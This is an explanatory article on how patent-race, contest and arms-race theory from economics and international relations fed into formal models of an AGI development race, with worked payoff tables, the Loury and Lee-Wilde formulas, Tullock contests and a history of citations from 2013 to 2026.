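# Patent-race and arms-race theory as foundations of AI race models

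## Race theory before AI, and how it reached AI strategy

An AGI race model is a formal model in which developers or states compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The modeller specifies the competitors, their options and what each gains or loses from every combination of choices, then deduces how they will behave. AGI race models have appeared since 2013, but most of their parts are older. Economists have modelled races between research laboratories since the 1970s, and scholars of international relations have theorised about arms races for even longer.

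The economists ask how much rival firms will spend to be first to a discovery. Their basic model is the patent race, in which firms pay for research and the first to make the discovery takes a prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the early versions to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in which each firm decides only once how much to invest. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues published a model of a race with several stages in 1983, and Harris and Vickers followed in 1985 and 1987. In these later models, firms watch one another's progress and respond to it, so a firm that has fallen behind may cut its effort. Alongside the patent race, economists developed the theory of contests, such as lobbying and lawsuits, in which each side spends effort it cannot recover for a chance at a prize.

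Scholars of international relations ask why states arm against each other when arms are expensive and often neither side wants a war. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, answered with two linked equations in which each state's arming depends on the other's arms, the burden of its own arms and its grievances. Another answer is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safe make another less safe, so both arm without wanting conflict.

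A patent race ends when somebody makes the discovery, whereas Richardson's arms race has no finish line. The two states may settle at some level of arms or keep building. Most AI authors describe an AGI race as having the finish line of a patent race and the mutual fear of an arms race, so both literatures apply to it.

### Nash equilibrium and two games

Both fields use the same few ideas from game theory. The central one is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody.

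Suppose two firms, A and B, compete for a prize worth 10. Each can build a small laboratory at a cost of 1 or a large one at a cost of 4. Firms with equal laboratories have equal chances, and a large laboratory beats a small one three times in four. If both build small, each expects 5 and pays 1, which leaves 4. If only A builds large, A expects 7.5 and pays 4, which leaves 3.5, while B expects 2.5 and pays 1, which leaves 1.5. If both build large, each expects 5 and pays 4, which leaves 1. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

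| Large laboratory costs 4 | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds small** | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **A builds large** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A cell is a Nash equilibrium if neither firm would gain by switching while the other stays put. When both firms build small laboratories, a firm that switches to a large one lowers its payoff from 4 to 3.5, so neither switches. In every other cell, a firm with a large laboratory gains half a point by switching to a small one. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to build small, and with these payoffs the firms have no reason to race.

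A small change in price is enough to alter this. Let the large laboratory cost 3, with everything else as before.

| Large laboratory costs 3 | B builds small | B builds large |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds small** | 4, 4 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| **A builds large** | 4.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Now each firm does better with a large laboratory, whether its rival builds small (4.5 instead of 4) or large (2 instead of 1.5). Both firms therefore build large and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both built small. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint. A promise to build small does not help, because each firm gains by breaking it. The firms will build small only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for building large or the prospect of meeting the same rival again and again.

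The stag hunt centres on a different problem. In this example, the price is still 3, but there is now a one-in-ten chance that a large laboratory, whoever owns it, causes an accident that destroys the prize for both firms. Expected winnings therefore fall by a tenth whenever at least one firm has built a large laboratory.

| Cost 3, one-in-ten risk of a shared accident | B builds small | B builds large |
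|---|---|---|
| **A builds small** | 4, 4 | 1.25, 3.75 |
| **A builds large** | 3.75, 1.25 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Against a small laboratory the best reply is now small (4 against 3.75), and against a large one it is large (1.5 against 1.25). The game therefore has two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both sides hold back by building small and one in which both race by building large. It is called a stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and with these numbers A does better by building small only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

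The accident risk determines which game the firms are playing. Below about 7 per cent, the example remains a prisoner's dilemma, and above 20 per cent, a small laboratory is the better choice whatever the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh find a related division in a much richer model, in which a firm facing low risk keeps developing regardless of its rival, and a firm facing high risk wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

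People disagree about which of these games describes AI. *Racing to Ruin* opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh think this suggests that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals do, which fits a stag hunt. It is also consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, since in both games both firms prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The games differ only in what a firm does when its rival has stopped and it could quietly carry on. In a prisoner's dilemma it carries on, so Amodei's worry about enforcement is most pressing in that case.

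Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a competitor that cares only about itself. In the laboratory example, going fast would be against a laboratory's own interests if the accident risk were above 20 per cent. Companies that hurry under those conditions misjudge their own interests, and better information could in principle correct the mistake.

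### From nuclear history to a formal model

People who wrote about advanced AI used the phrase "arms race" long before they used race theory. Some links between AI writing and the older theory are documented by citations, while others are only resemblances, where an author makes the same argument without naming the earlier work.

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about military rivalry, already used the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories, or military production under the full control of AI, would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable, because each side would feel pressure to begin a full-scale build-up before the other did. Gubrud argues that states with separate armed forces within reach of each other have the beginnings of an arms race, even without ill will between them. This is very close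 to the security dilemma, but Gubrud does not use the term there and cites no source for the idea.

The next step was Shulman's (2009) *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, which considered whether states could regulate AI before an "intelligence explosion", a very fast run of progress in which AI systems design their own successors. The abstract compares this prospect with past experience of nuclear weapons. It mentions competition between jurisdictions as a reason regulation might fail, but names no theory of arms races.

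The political scientist McIntosh applied the security dilemma to AI, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and other means of altering human beings in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (2010). McIntosh credits the term to Herz (1950), cites Jervis for the spiral of rivalry and mistrust that can follow, and cites Glaser for the point that the dilemma gets worse when nobody can tell offensive from defensive capabilities. McIntosh argues that fear of falling behind a possible adversary makes attempts at regulation virtually certain to fail. The international-relations half of the older theory had therefore reached a discussion of AI by 2010. However, McIntosh's paper made no use of a formal model and was mainly about human enhancement, and the paper that introduced the first AGI race model did not cite it.

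Two of those people, Shulman and Armstrong, announced their plan in an extended abstract (2011). They wrote that the study of nuclear weapons offered both evidence and theory for thinking about an AI arms race. They promised a simple game-theoretic model in which the risk of catastrophe would depend on the number of competitors, the random noise in development times, the rate at which a developer could trade risk for speed, and how strongly each competitor wanted to be the first to develop safe AI. The list has much in common with a patent race, where a random date of discovery is central, but this too is only a resemblance. The references cover intelligence explosions, global catastrophes, military robots and a 1946 Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but include no work on patent races or the theory of arms races.

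The finished model came out in October 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present "a simple model of an AI arms race". Teams differ in capability, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The authors solve for the Nash equilibrium and add that the model could apply to other technology races in which arriving first brings a large benefit.

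The report's reference list has seven entries. Good (1965), Chalmers (2010) and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) deal with the intelligence explosion, while Omohundro (2008) and Yudkowsky (2008) deal with the dangers of powerful AI. The remaining two, by the authors or their colleagues, are on confining an AI to answering questions and on information that does harm when it spreads. The list includes nothing on patent races, contests or arms races, and no source for Nash equilibrium. Leaving out a source for Nash equilibrium is ordinary because the concept is standard textbook material, and an eight-page report has little room for a literature survey. But readers could not have learned from the report that economists had spent more than thirty years studying rivals who race for a prize, though the authors may still have known the older work.

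The report's reception on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI risk meet, supports this. The poster who introduced it there, in *A model of AI development*, asked readers for the most similar work they knew of. The poster expected that somebody would have modelled nuclear risks in this way, but could not name an example. One commenter offered the Diamond–Dybvig model of bank runs as a distant analogy. In that model, depositors leave their money alone as long as they expect others to do so, and rush to withdraw it once they expect a rush. The commenter suggested that the AI equivalent would be a model in which either every team is careful or every team hurries, but did not know whether a realistic model would behave like that.

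Later work gave the guess some support. A bank run has the two-equilibrium structure of a stag hunt, and in 2026 Fudenberg and Koh derived a similar pair of equilibria for AI firms. The same commenter asked what would happen if the race ran over several rounds and each team's decisions revealed something about what it knew, but worried that such a model might be intractable. In the 1980s, Fudenberg and colleagues, and Harris and Vickers, had published models in which firms observe and respond to each other's progress, but nobody in the thread mentioned them. Another commenter raised an objection that applies to every model in this literature, which is that whoever chooses the parameters can steer the result. The commenter wrote that skimping on safety can save a company money, but a reputation for accidents harms it. The 2013 model includes the trade-off between a better chance of winning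 and a higher risk of disaster, but not the effect on reputation.

Within two months, Tomasik (2013) had at least called for the older theory. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, an essay from December 2013 with revisions up to 2016, Tomasik cites the Oxford report and calls for better game theory and better international-relations scholarship on what causes arms races and how to avert them. Tomasik remarks that scholars have sometimes modelled arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas with imperfect information, but gives no source and takes the formal theory no further. The essay's documented borrowing is from the history of arms control, where it cites Ted Greenwood's studies of how little arms control has restrained military technology.

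Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the Oxford report with two others, then discussed the race dynamic in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached a far larger readership. An online reading group discussed the book's last chapters in 2015. In *Superintelligence 28*, the group's post on collaboration, a commentator found it unclear how well the book's "simple arms race model" matched the real situation, since arms races can grow out of competition between firms, state research for national security, or a mixture of both. The commentator was requesting further research on subjects that the two older literatures already covered. The post's discussion questions also included whether Bostrom's model captured what would happen without big efforts to coordinate. All this is weak evidence that ideas passed from economics or international relations into AI strategy, because it mainly shows that Bostrom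 and his 2013 co-authors influenced their own readers.

### Deliberate borrowing, 2018 to 2026

The change began in the summer of 2018 at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had published the 2013 report. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then led the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI, set out a research agenda for the political and institutional side of advanced AI in *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018). In the section on race dynamics, he defines a technology race by its large gains from relative advantage and warns that competitors will take too little care before deploying a system. He then calls on researchers to "integrate and develop models of technology/arms races". In a footnote, he gives the Oxford model as the example for AI and adds that the wider modelling literature is large and includes work on auctions, patent races and market competition.

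Dafoe uses earlier race theory to question a belief held by many people in AI strategy, that a race is more dangerous the smaller the leader's margin. Dafoe calls the belief plausible and important but asks whether it is robust, citing a model by Johannes Hörner (2004) in which the race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Someone who knew only the 2013 report would have had less reason to doubt the belief. Dafoe also recommends studying nuclear and other arms races, patent races, and slower changes such as electrification, and asks how each fails as an analogy.

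The reading list for this programme already existed, and Dafoe recommends it elsewhere in the agenda. Remco Zwetsloot compiled *Syllabus* (2018), a list of readings on AI and international security, after a two-week research camp at Yale that May. It includes only three papers on the idea of an AI race itself, one of them the Oxford model, and Zwetsloot comments that none of them goes very deep. The other readings in its section on races come from the two older fields.

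Zwetsloot assigned international relations readings by Fearon and Glaser on arms races in general and by Koubi on races in military technology. Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma appears earlier in the syllabus, under the balance between offence and defence. The economics readings were Harris and Vickers on racing under uncertainty, a paper by Budd, Harris and Vickers on whether the gap between two firms tends to grow or shrink, Konrad on contests in which the side that is behind becomes discouraged, and Tirole's 1988 textbook. According to a short note in the syllabus, the economists' early models described a single competition for one discovery, while later ones described a sequence of innovations in which firms try to dominate a market and often hope to drive competitors out of it.

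In the notes, Zwetsloot warned of "several clear disanalogies" between races in either field and a possible race in AI. One is that spending on AI can earn commercial returns, whereas spending on arms is mostly a drain on resources. Zwetsloot also noted that quick imitation may weaken the incentive to invest, since a lead will not last, but may also make the race fiercer by keeping competitors close together. The older models therefore do not give a single answer that applies directly to AI.

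These two documents are the first in this line to cite both literatures deliberately. One is a list of questions and the other a list of readings, and neither contains a model. On the economists' side, the gap between patent-race theory and AI race models closed in 2026, when Drew Fudenberg of MIT, who co-wrote the 1983 paper that introduced multistage patent races, published two AI race models with Andrew Koh of Columbia University.

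Of Fudenberg and Koh's two 2026 papers, *Racing to Ruin*, from July, cites more of the earlier theory, including the patent-race papers from Loury onwards, Tullock (1980) on contests, and the Oxford model in its 2016 journal version. Fudenberg and Koh also explain how their model differs from these. Teams in the Oxford model choose their level of safety once, so the question of whether one firm can see another stop never arises. Firms in the older patent races do watch each other, but they face no shared risk of disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, from September, takes as its starting point Amodei's call that month for pacing, which means holding the speed of capability development to the speed at which safety work advances. It cites Dafoe's agenda among works that analyse AI competition without a formal model, and thanks Dafoe for helpful conversations. The acknowledgement documents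 a personal link between the 2018 programme and the 2026 models, but the paper does not establish whether the agenda prompted the work.

These models draw much less on theory about states. The literature reviews in the two papers mention neither Richardson nor Jervis. The main link is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Fudenberg and Koh cite for the idea that rivals may restrain themselves when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. Zwetsloot had recommended the same book eight years earlier.

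International relations scholars have separately taken up the subject of AGI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania centre, commissioned with the research organisation RAND. The papers, by contributors from AI, international relations and national security, consider how competition for AGI, particularly between the United States and China, may affect international stability. One question they address is whether the greatest danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before anybody has AGI.

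## Patent races: a prize for the first and a random date of discovery

Economists first modelled patent races to find out whether an industry innovates more with many firms or with few. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, described two traditions that disagree about this. One goes back to Adam Smith and favours competition. The other comes from Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that entrepreneurs innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. Loury's model accommodates both traditions because its firms compete to become the monopolist.

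### How the model works

Each firm decides once, at the start, how much to spend on research, x. This spending determines its hazard rate h(x), which is the chance per year of making the discovery, given that the firm has not made it yet. If the hazard rate stays at h, the probability of a discovery within t years is 1 − e^(−ht), and the average wait is 1/h years. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.5 waits two years on average, but it has an 8 per cent chance of still searching after five.

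More spending raises a firm's hazard rate, though beyond some point each extra unit adds less than the one before. The firms' discovery dates are independent, so their hazard rates add up. If one firm has a hazard rate of h and its rivals have a total rate of a, somebody makes the discovery at the rate h + a, and that firm is first with probability h/(h + a).

The first discoverer takes a prize worth V on the day of discovery, and the others get nothing. (Loury's own prize is a permanent stream of income, and V here stands for the value of the whole stream.) Firms prefer money sooner, so they discount the future at a rate r per year, and a prize that arrives after t years is worth V·e^(−rt) today. The chance of winning at about time t is proportional to h·e^(−(h+a)t). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible dates gives the expected prize, and subtracting the spending gives the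 firm's payoff:

V·h(x) / (r + h(x) + a) − x

In this formula the discount rate r has the same effect as one more rival, because a firm loses value to delay at the rate r just as it loses the prize to competitors at the rate a. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that if the firms are so patient that r is close to zero, and the hazard rate is proportional to spending, the formula becomes that of a Tullock contest, a standard model in which rivals compete by spending.

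Each firm chooses the x that gives it the highest payoff, taking its rivals' hazard rate as given. At that level of spending, one more unit of money raises the expected prize by exactly one unit:

V·h′(x)·(r + a) / (r + h(x) + a)² = 1

Here h′(x) is the increase in the hazard rate that one more unit of money buys. The equation is called the first-order condition, and its term (r + a) explains why firms race. The r reflects the benefit of having the prize sooner, and the a reflects the benefit of taking it from a rival who would otherwise have won. Firms maximizing their joint payoff would count only the r, because moving the prize from one firm to another doesn't increase the total.

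### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, the discount rate is 0.1 per year, and each firm's hazard rate is the square root of its spending. If each firm spends 12.5, its hazard rate is about 3.54, and one more unit of spending raises that rate by 0.141. The left side of the first-order condition is then 100 × 0.141 × 3.64 / 7.17², which is 1 apart from rounding, so spending 12.5 each is the Nash equilibrium. The same calculation with r in place of (r + a) gives the spending that maximizes the joint payoff.

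| | Each firm spends | Average wait for the discovery | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms maximize their joint payoff** | 1.1 | 0.48 years | 46.6 |
| **Firms race** | 12.5 | 0.14 years | 36.8 |

Racing firms spend more than eleven times as much and make the discovery about four months sooner. The earlier discovery raises the discounted value of the prize to the two firms together by 3.2, but they spend an extra 22.8 to get it.

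The loss has two causes. The first is that each firm ignores the harm to its rival's chance of the prize. About 97 per cent of what a firm gains from a little extra spending comes out of its rival's expected winnings, and only 3 per cent comes from the earlier discovery. The second cause is duplicated spending. If one firm worked alone with its budget of 12.5, the expected prize after discounting would be 97.3. A second laboratory of the same size costs another 12.5 but raises this by only 1.3, to 98.6. The second firm still pays for its laboratory because it values its even chance of being first. *Distributional Competition* (2026) describes the same gap between private and social value in a more general race, in which firms choose among whole distributions of discovery dates. A private firm values the full patent prize, while a planner values only how much sooner the discovery comes than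 it otherwise would.

If the discount rate r were zero, cooperating firms would have no reason to hurry and would spend almost nothing, while racing firms would still spend 12.5 each because of their rivalry.

The example is also a prisoner's dilemma if each firm must choose between the two spending levels in the table. If its rival spends 1.1, a firm gets 46.6 by spending 1.1 and 63.1 by spending 12.5. If its rival spends 12.5, it gets 21.2 by spending 1.1 and 36.8 by spending 12.5.

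### Paying at the start or paying until somebody wins

Loury concluded that as more firms join the race, each spends less, although the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are pursuing it. A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption in a short reply, *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, and found that each firm spends more as others join.

In Loury's model a firm pays for all its research on the first day. If a rival makes the discovery a week later, the money is gone. Lee and Wilde's firms may pay a fixed sum F at the start, but then they pay for research at a rate of x per year and stop as soon as anybody wins. The payoff becomes:

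(V·h(x) − x) / (r + h(x) + a) − F

The yearly cost is now divided by the same denominator as the prize. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explains how this changes a firm's response to an extra rival. In Loury's model, the rival lowers the firm's chance of winning but leaves its costs unchanged, so the firm cuts its spending. In Lee and Wilde's model, the rival also lowers the firm's expected cost by shortening the race. A high rate of research is then less of a commitment, so each firm raises its rate.

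The table shows the difference in a numerical example. The prize is still 100 and the discount rate is still 0.1, but research is a tenth as productive as before, so that the race lasts long enough for running costs to matter. F is zero.

| Number of firms | Loury: each firm pays at the start | Lee and Wilde: each firm pays per year | Lee and Wilde: each firm's expected total, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
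| 1 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 20.0 | 8.6 |

In Loury's model, a lone firm spends more when a first rival arrives, because it now has somebody to beat. From the third identical firm onward, each new entrant makes the others spend less.

The last column shows that the two models contradict each other less than they appear to. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis that reviews this literature, objects that comparing Loury's x with Lee and Wilde's x means comparing a lump sum with a yearly rate. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms spend faster as rivals arrive, but the race also ends sooner, and in this example each firm's expected total spending falls, as it does in Loury's model. A forecaster can use the yearly rate to predict how intense research will be on a given day, and the total to predict how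 much money each firm will spend on the race.

Real research has both sunk and ongoing costs. Vickers sketches a model in which laboratories and equipment are a sunk cost while researchers draw salaries until somebody wins, and finds that an extra firm may then raise or lower each firm's effort. A regulator therefore cannot predict from the theory alone whether admitting another competitor will make the existing ones work harder.

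Loury's conclusions that firms overinvest and that free entry brings too many firms into the race do not depend on the timing of costs. With two firms in Lee and Wilde's version of the example, each spends 12.9 per year during the race, while firms that maximized their joint payoff would spend 3.2.

### Who enters the race

So far the number of firms has been fixed. In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) let outsiders join the race as long as they expect a profit, so the structure of the industry is a result of the model rather than an assumption.

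Dasgupta and Stiglitz distinguish competition in the market for existing products, which reduces innovation compared with monopoly, from competition in research, which increases it, possibly beyond what is best for society. They also find that firms may do research too fast while taking too little risk, hurrying along fairly safe lines of research and neglecting bolder ones. Risk here means the uncertainty of a research project, not danger to the public.

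Under some conditions, an existing monopolist will try to win the race just to keep others out. Suppose it earns 10 a year alone, but it and a newcomer would each earn 4 if the newcomer won the patent. The newcomer would gain 4 a year by winning, but the monopolist would lose 6 a year by letting it win, so the monopolist has more reason to spend. Vickers notes that this argument has been disputed. Reinganum argued in 1983 that an uncertain date of discovery can reverse the conclusion.

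Free entry may also leave laboratories at an inefficient size. A very small laboratory may achieve little for its money and a very large one may run into diminishing returns, so an intermediate size can yield the most progress per unit of spending. In Loury's model, firms enter until profits are gone, which leaves every laboratory below that size. In Lee and Wilde's model, laboratories end up above it. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's model, they reach it exactly, but only because each firm ignores its own effect on the date of discovery. Vickers points out that even this market may have too many or too few firms.

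Dasgupta and Stiglitz identified whether firms share the same luck as the critical influence on how many take part in a patent race. They looked at two extremes. In one, as in Loury's model, each firm's luck is independent, so a second laboratory can succeed where the first fails. In the other, the problem is equally hard for everyone, and the firm that does the most research is certain to win. Vickers worked out cases in between. As luck becomes more widely shared, a free-entry race supports fewer firms, but each does more research because a small advantage in effort is more likely to decide the outcome.

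### Effort that changes over time

Reinganum replaced each firm's single decision at the start with a choice of research rate for every moment up to a deadline, after which the firm gives up. Firms build up knowledge as they research, and each piece has the same chance of completing the invention. The cost of research rises with the square of its pace. Every firm knows the rules, costs and prizes, but not what its rivals have found.

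In Reinganum's model, when a patent gives the winner everything, firms work harder as time passes and when they have more rivals. The second result agrees with Lee and Wilde. If the deadline is very far away, each of n firms works at a rate proportional to e^(rt)·(2n − 2)/(2n − 1), where r is the discount rate and t is time. Going from two firms to three raises the fraction from 2/3 to 4/5, and each firm's effort grows at the discount rate without limit.

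Vickers traces the acceleration in Reinganum's model to an unusual assumption. The prize has the same value in today's money whenever the discovery comes, while later research costs count for less, so the prize grows relative to the cost of pursuing it. Vickers discounted both in the same way, removed the deadline, and found that each firm works at a constant rate, the same as in Lee and Wilde's much simpler model. Until someone wins, the race ahead is the same each day, so firms have no reason to change pace.

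Reinganum's analysis of the losing firms has held up better. A firm that loses the race may still earn something by copying the invention. The more imitators earn, the less research every firm does. Even if imitators earn as much as the inventor, firms still do some research, because the others might all fail.

Imitation can also reverse the effect of extra firms. In one of Reinganum's examples, all n firms share the market after the discovery, and each earns 4/(n + 1)² of what a monopoly would be worth. With two firms, each would get 44 per cent of that value, and with three, 25 per cent. The prize shrinks so quickly as rivals arrive that each firm does less research. A policy that spreads the gains from a discovery may therefore slow a race, but it may also delay a useful invention.

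### How far the assumptions can be trusted

The most restrictive assumption is that a firm's past research does not affect its chance of making the discovery. A firm that has searched without success for ten years is as likely to succeed next month as a newcomer that spends the same amount. This keeps the formulas simple, because they can omit how much research each firm has done, but it also means that no firm can be ahead. Reinganum's model allows firms to respond to differences in accumulated knowledge, but in equilibrium they have no reason to. Vickers concludes that models of this type are "not really models of races at all", since past effort matters in a race. Studying whether a narrow lead is more dangerous than a wide one therefore requires the later models with several stages.

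A single prize of known size is a reasonable simplification for a drug patent, but it fails when the prize depends on who wins, as in the monopolist's case, or when one discovery affects the next. Vickers studied a sequence of patents in which winning one race changes a firm's market position in the next. One firm may become steadily more dominant, or the lead may keep passing between firms, depending on how they compete for customers.

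The overinvestment result has a different weakness, which is that it compares firms' spending with what would be best for the firms, and society may value the discovery more than they do. Vickers considers this likely for ordinary inventions, because a monopolist charges too much and so too few people use the invention. In the first two-firm example, with its prize of 100, the racing pace would be right for society if the discovery were worth about 36 times the prize. If research is a tenth as productive, as in Loury's column of the second table, the figure falls to 4.5 times. In general, with two laboratories and costs paid at the start, the racing pace is right for society when the discovery's social value equals the private prize multiplied by (r + a)/r, and too slow when the social value is higher.

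A private prize can also exceed the discovery's value to society. A patent that only moves customers from one firm to another creates little new value, and a technology that harms outsiders may be worth less to the public than to its owner. The formula for a firm's payoff is the same in all these cases, so it predicts how firms will behave but not whether they move too fast or too slowly, which depends on the discovery's value to everyone else.

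### What AGI race models kept

The Oxford model of 2013 has the prize for being first and the single decision made at the start, but not the random date of discovery. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on that model. In its race, competitors raise their scores by giving up safety, and the highest score wins. The nature of the race does not include time or a discount rate, so hurrying brings no benefit from an earlier discovery and can only change who wins and how safe the result is.

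The losers' payoff is closer to Reinganum's than to Loury's. If the winner avoids a disaster, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of it. The losers get nothing when e is 1, as in Loury's race, and as much as the winner when e is 0, so in that case teams have no reason to race.

Later models brought time back in but used the hazard rate differently. In Loury's race, it is the rate at which a firm makes the discovery, whereas in the two AI models by Fudenberg and Koh it is the rate at which a disaster strikes every firm. Their *Racing to Ruin* also replaces the single prize with profits that each firm earns throughout the race, which rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Both models have the competitive pressure of a patent race, but they are mainly about how fast and how far firms will push a dangerous technology.

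Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, stays closer to the original patent-race models and names Loury and Dasgupta and Stiglitz among its foundations. Each laboratory chooses one fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable, much as Loury's firms choose one budget. The laboratories then compete for a commercial prize, and an earlier arrival date improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. Past progress matters in this model, because capability accumulates and more capable models speed up further research. But a laboratory cannot change its share if a rival pulls ahead.

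Gan separates a laboratory's two reasons for speed, as Loury's first-order condition does. Arriving earlier brings the gains forward and improves the odds of beating a rival. A rule that slows every laboratory equally delays the gains but leaves those odds unchanged. Gan then adds the danger that one laboratory's speed creates for the others. Gan still compares what laboratories do separately with what would be best for them jointly, and points out that the latter is not the same as what is best for society, because it leaves out the benefits to consumers and the losses of everybody outside the laboratories.

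## Contests and tournaments: how effort becomes a chance of winning

Contest theory goes directly from spending to the chance of winning, without the date of discovery in Loury's race, so it applies to lobbying, lawsuits, elections and wars as well as research. A contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into each side's probability of winning.

### Tullock's rule

The best-known contest success function comes from Gordon Tullock (1980), an economist who studied rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing something. In Tullock's rule, n players compete for a prize worth V, and a player who spends xᵢ wins with probability:

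xᵢ^R / (x₁^R + x₂^R + … + xₙ^R)

The exponent R (unrelated to the discount rate r) measures decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in effort raises the probability of winning. When R is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of money buys one ticket. A player who spends 3 against a rival's 1 wins three times in four, like the large laboratory in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example.

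Everybody pays, including the losers, so a player's payoff is V times its chance of winning, minus its spending. Suppose a player spends x and each of its n − 1 rivals spends y. One more unit of spending raises the player's expected prize by:

V·R·x^(R−1)·(n−1)·y^R / (x^R + (n−1)·y^R)²

At the player's best level of spending, this gain equals 1, the cost of the unit. Identical players spend the same amount in a symmetric equilibrium, so y equals x and the condition shrinks to V·R·(n−1)/(n²·x) = 1. Each player therefore spends:

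x = R(n−1)V/n²

The table applies this to a prize of 100 with R equal to 1.

| Players | Each spends | All spend together | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The third column also gives rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the players together spend trying to win it. It rises from 50 per cent with two players to 80 per cent with five, although each player spends less. If two players could agree to spend 1 each, they would still have even chances, and each would expect to gain 49 instead of 25.

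Extra spending brings the discovery sooner in Loury's race, but in Tullock's contest it affects only who wins, so all of it is wasted from the players' joint point of view. Outsiders may still benefit if the effort is research, but probably not if it is lobbying for a licence.

### More decisive contests and the all-pay auction

As R grows, a small lead becomes more valuable and players spend more to get it. The next table shows this for two players and a prize of 100.

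| R | Chance of winning for a player who spends 10 per cent more than its rival | Each spends in equilibrium | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 50 | 0 |

At R = 2 the two players together spend the full value of the prize. The formula fails for higher values of R. At R = 3 it implies that each player spends 75 and expects to lose 25, but a player can always get zero by staying out. With more players the limit on R is lower, at n/(n−1), which is 1.25 for five players.

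If R is 50, a player who spends 10 per cent more than its rival wins 99 per cent of the time. As R rises without limit, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender always wins and the losers don't get their spending back. The highest score also always wins in the 2013 AI race model. No fixed pair of efforts is an equilibrium in an all-pay auction. If both players spend 50, either can guarantee a win by spending 51. If a player expects its rival to spend 100, it does better by spending nothing.

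In equilibrium, both players choose their spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A player who spends 30 then wins 30 per cent of the time, so the expected prize is 30, which only covers the spending. The same holds for every other amount, so neither player can do better than break even on average. The players spend an average of 50 each, or 100 together, and in half of all such contests they spend more in total than the prize is worth.

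R can also be interpreted in terms of luck. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) reviews a derivation in which each player's performance is its effort multiplied by a random number, and the best performance wins. For one distribution of these numbers, the chances of winning follow Tullock's rule exactly. R is low when the random numbers vary a lot and high when they vary little. As R approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. Hausken (2016) gives "contest intensity" as another name for decisiveness.

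### What a side gets if it spends nothing

In Tullock's rule, only the ratio between the players' efforts affects their chances, so a player who makes no effort is certain to lose if its rival makes any. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, objected that this rules out two outcomes that occur in the world: peace, where neither side makes any effort, and submission, where only one side does. Peace is not an equilibrium because, if the two sides would otherwise share the prize evenly, either can take all of it with the slightest effort. Neither is submission, because an unopposed side would win just as surely with less effort and so would keep reducing it.

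Hirshleifer proposed that the chances should depend on the difference between efforts instead. A side that spends x against a rival's y wins with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(k(y−x)))

A higher k, like a higher R, makes a given lead more decisive. A side that spends nothing still has a 1/(1 + e^(ky)) chance of winning. The expression can also represent the share of the spoils a side keeps. Hirshleifer reasons that a nation that surrenders rarely loses everything, because even an unopposed victor finds it costly to locate and extract all the wealth.

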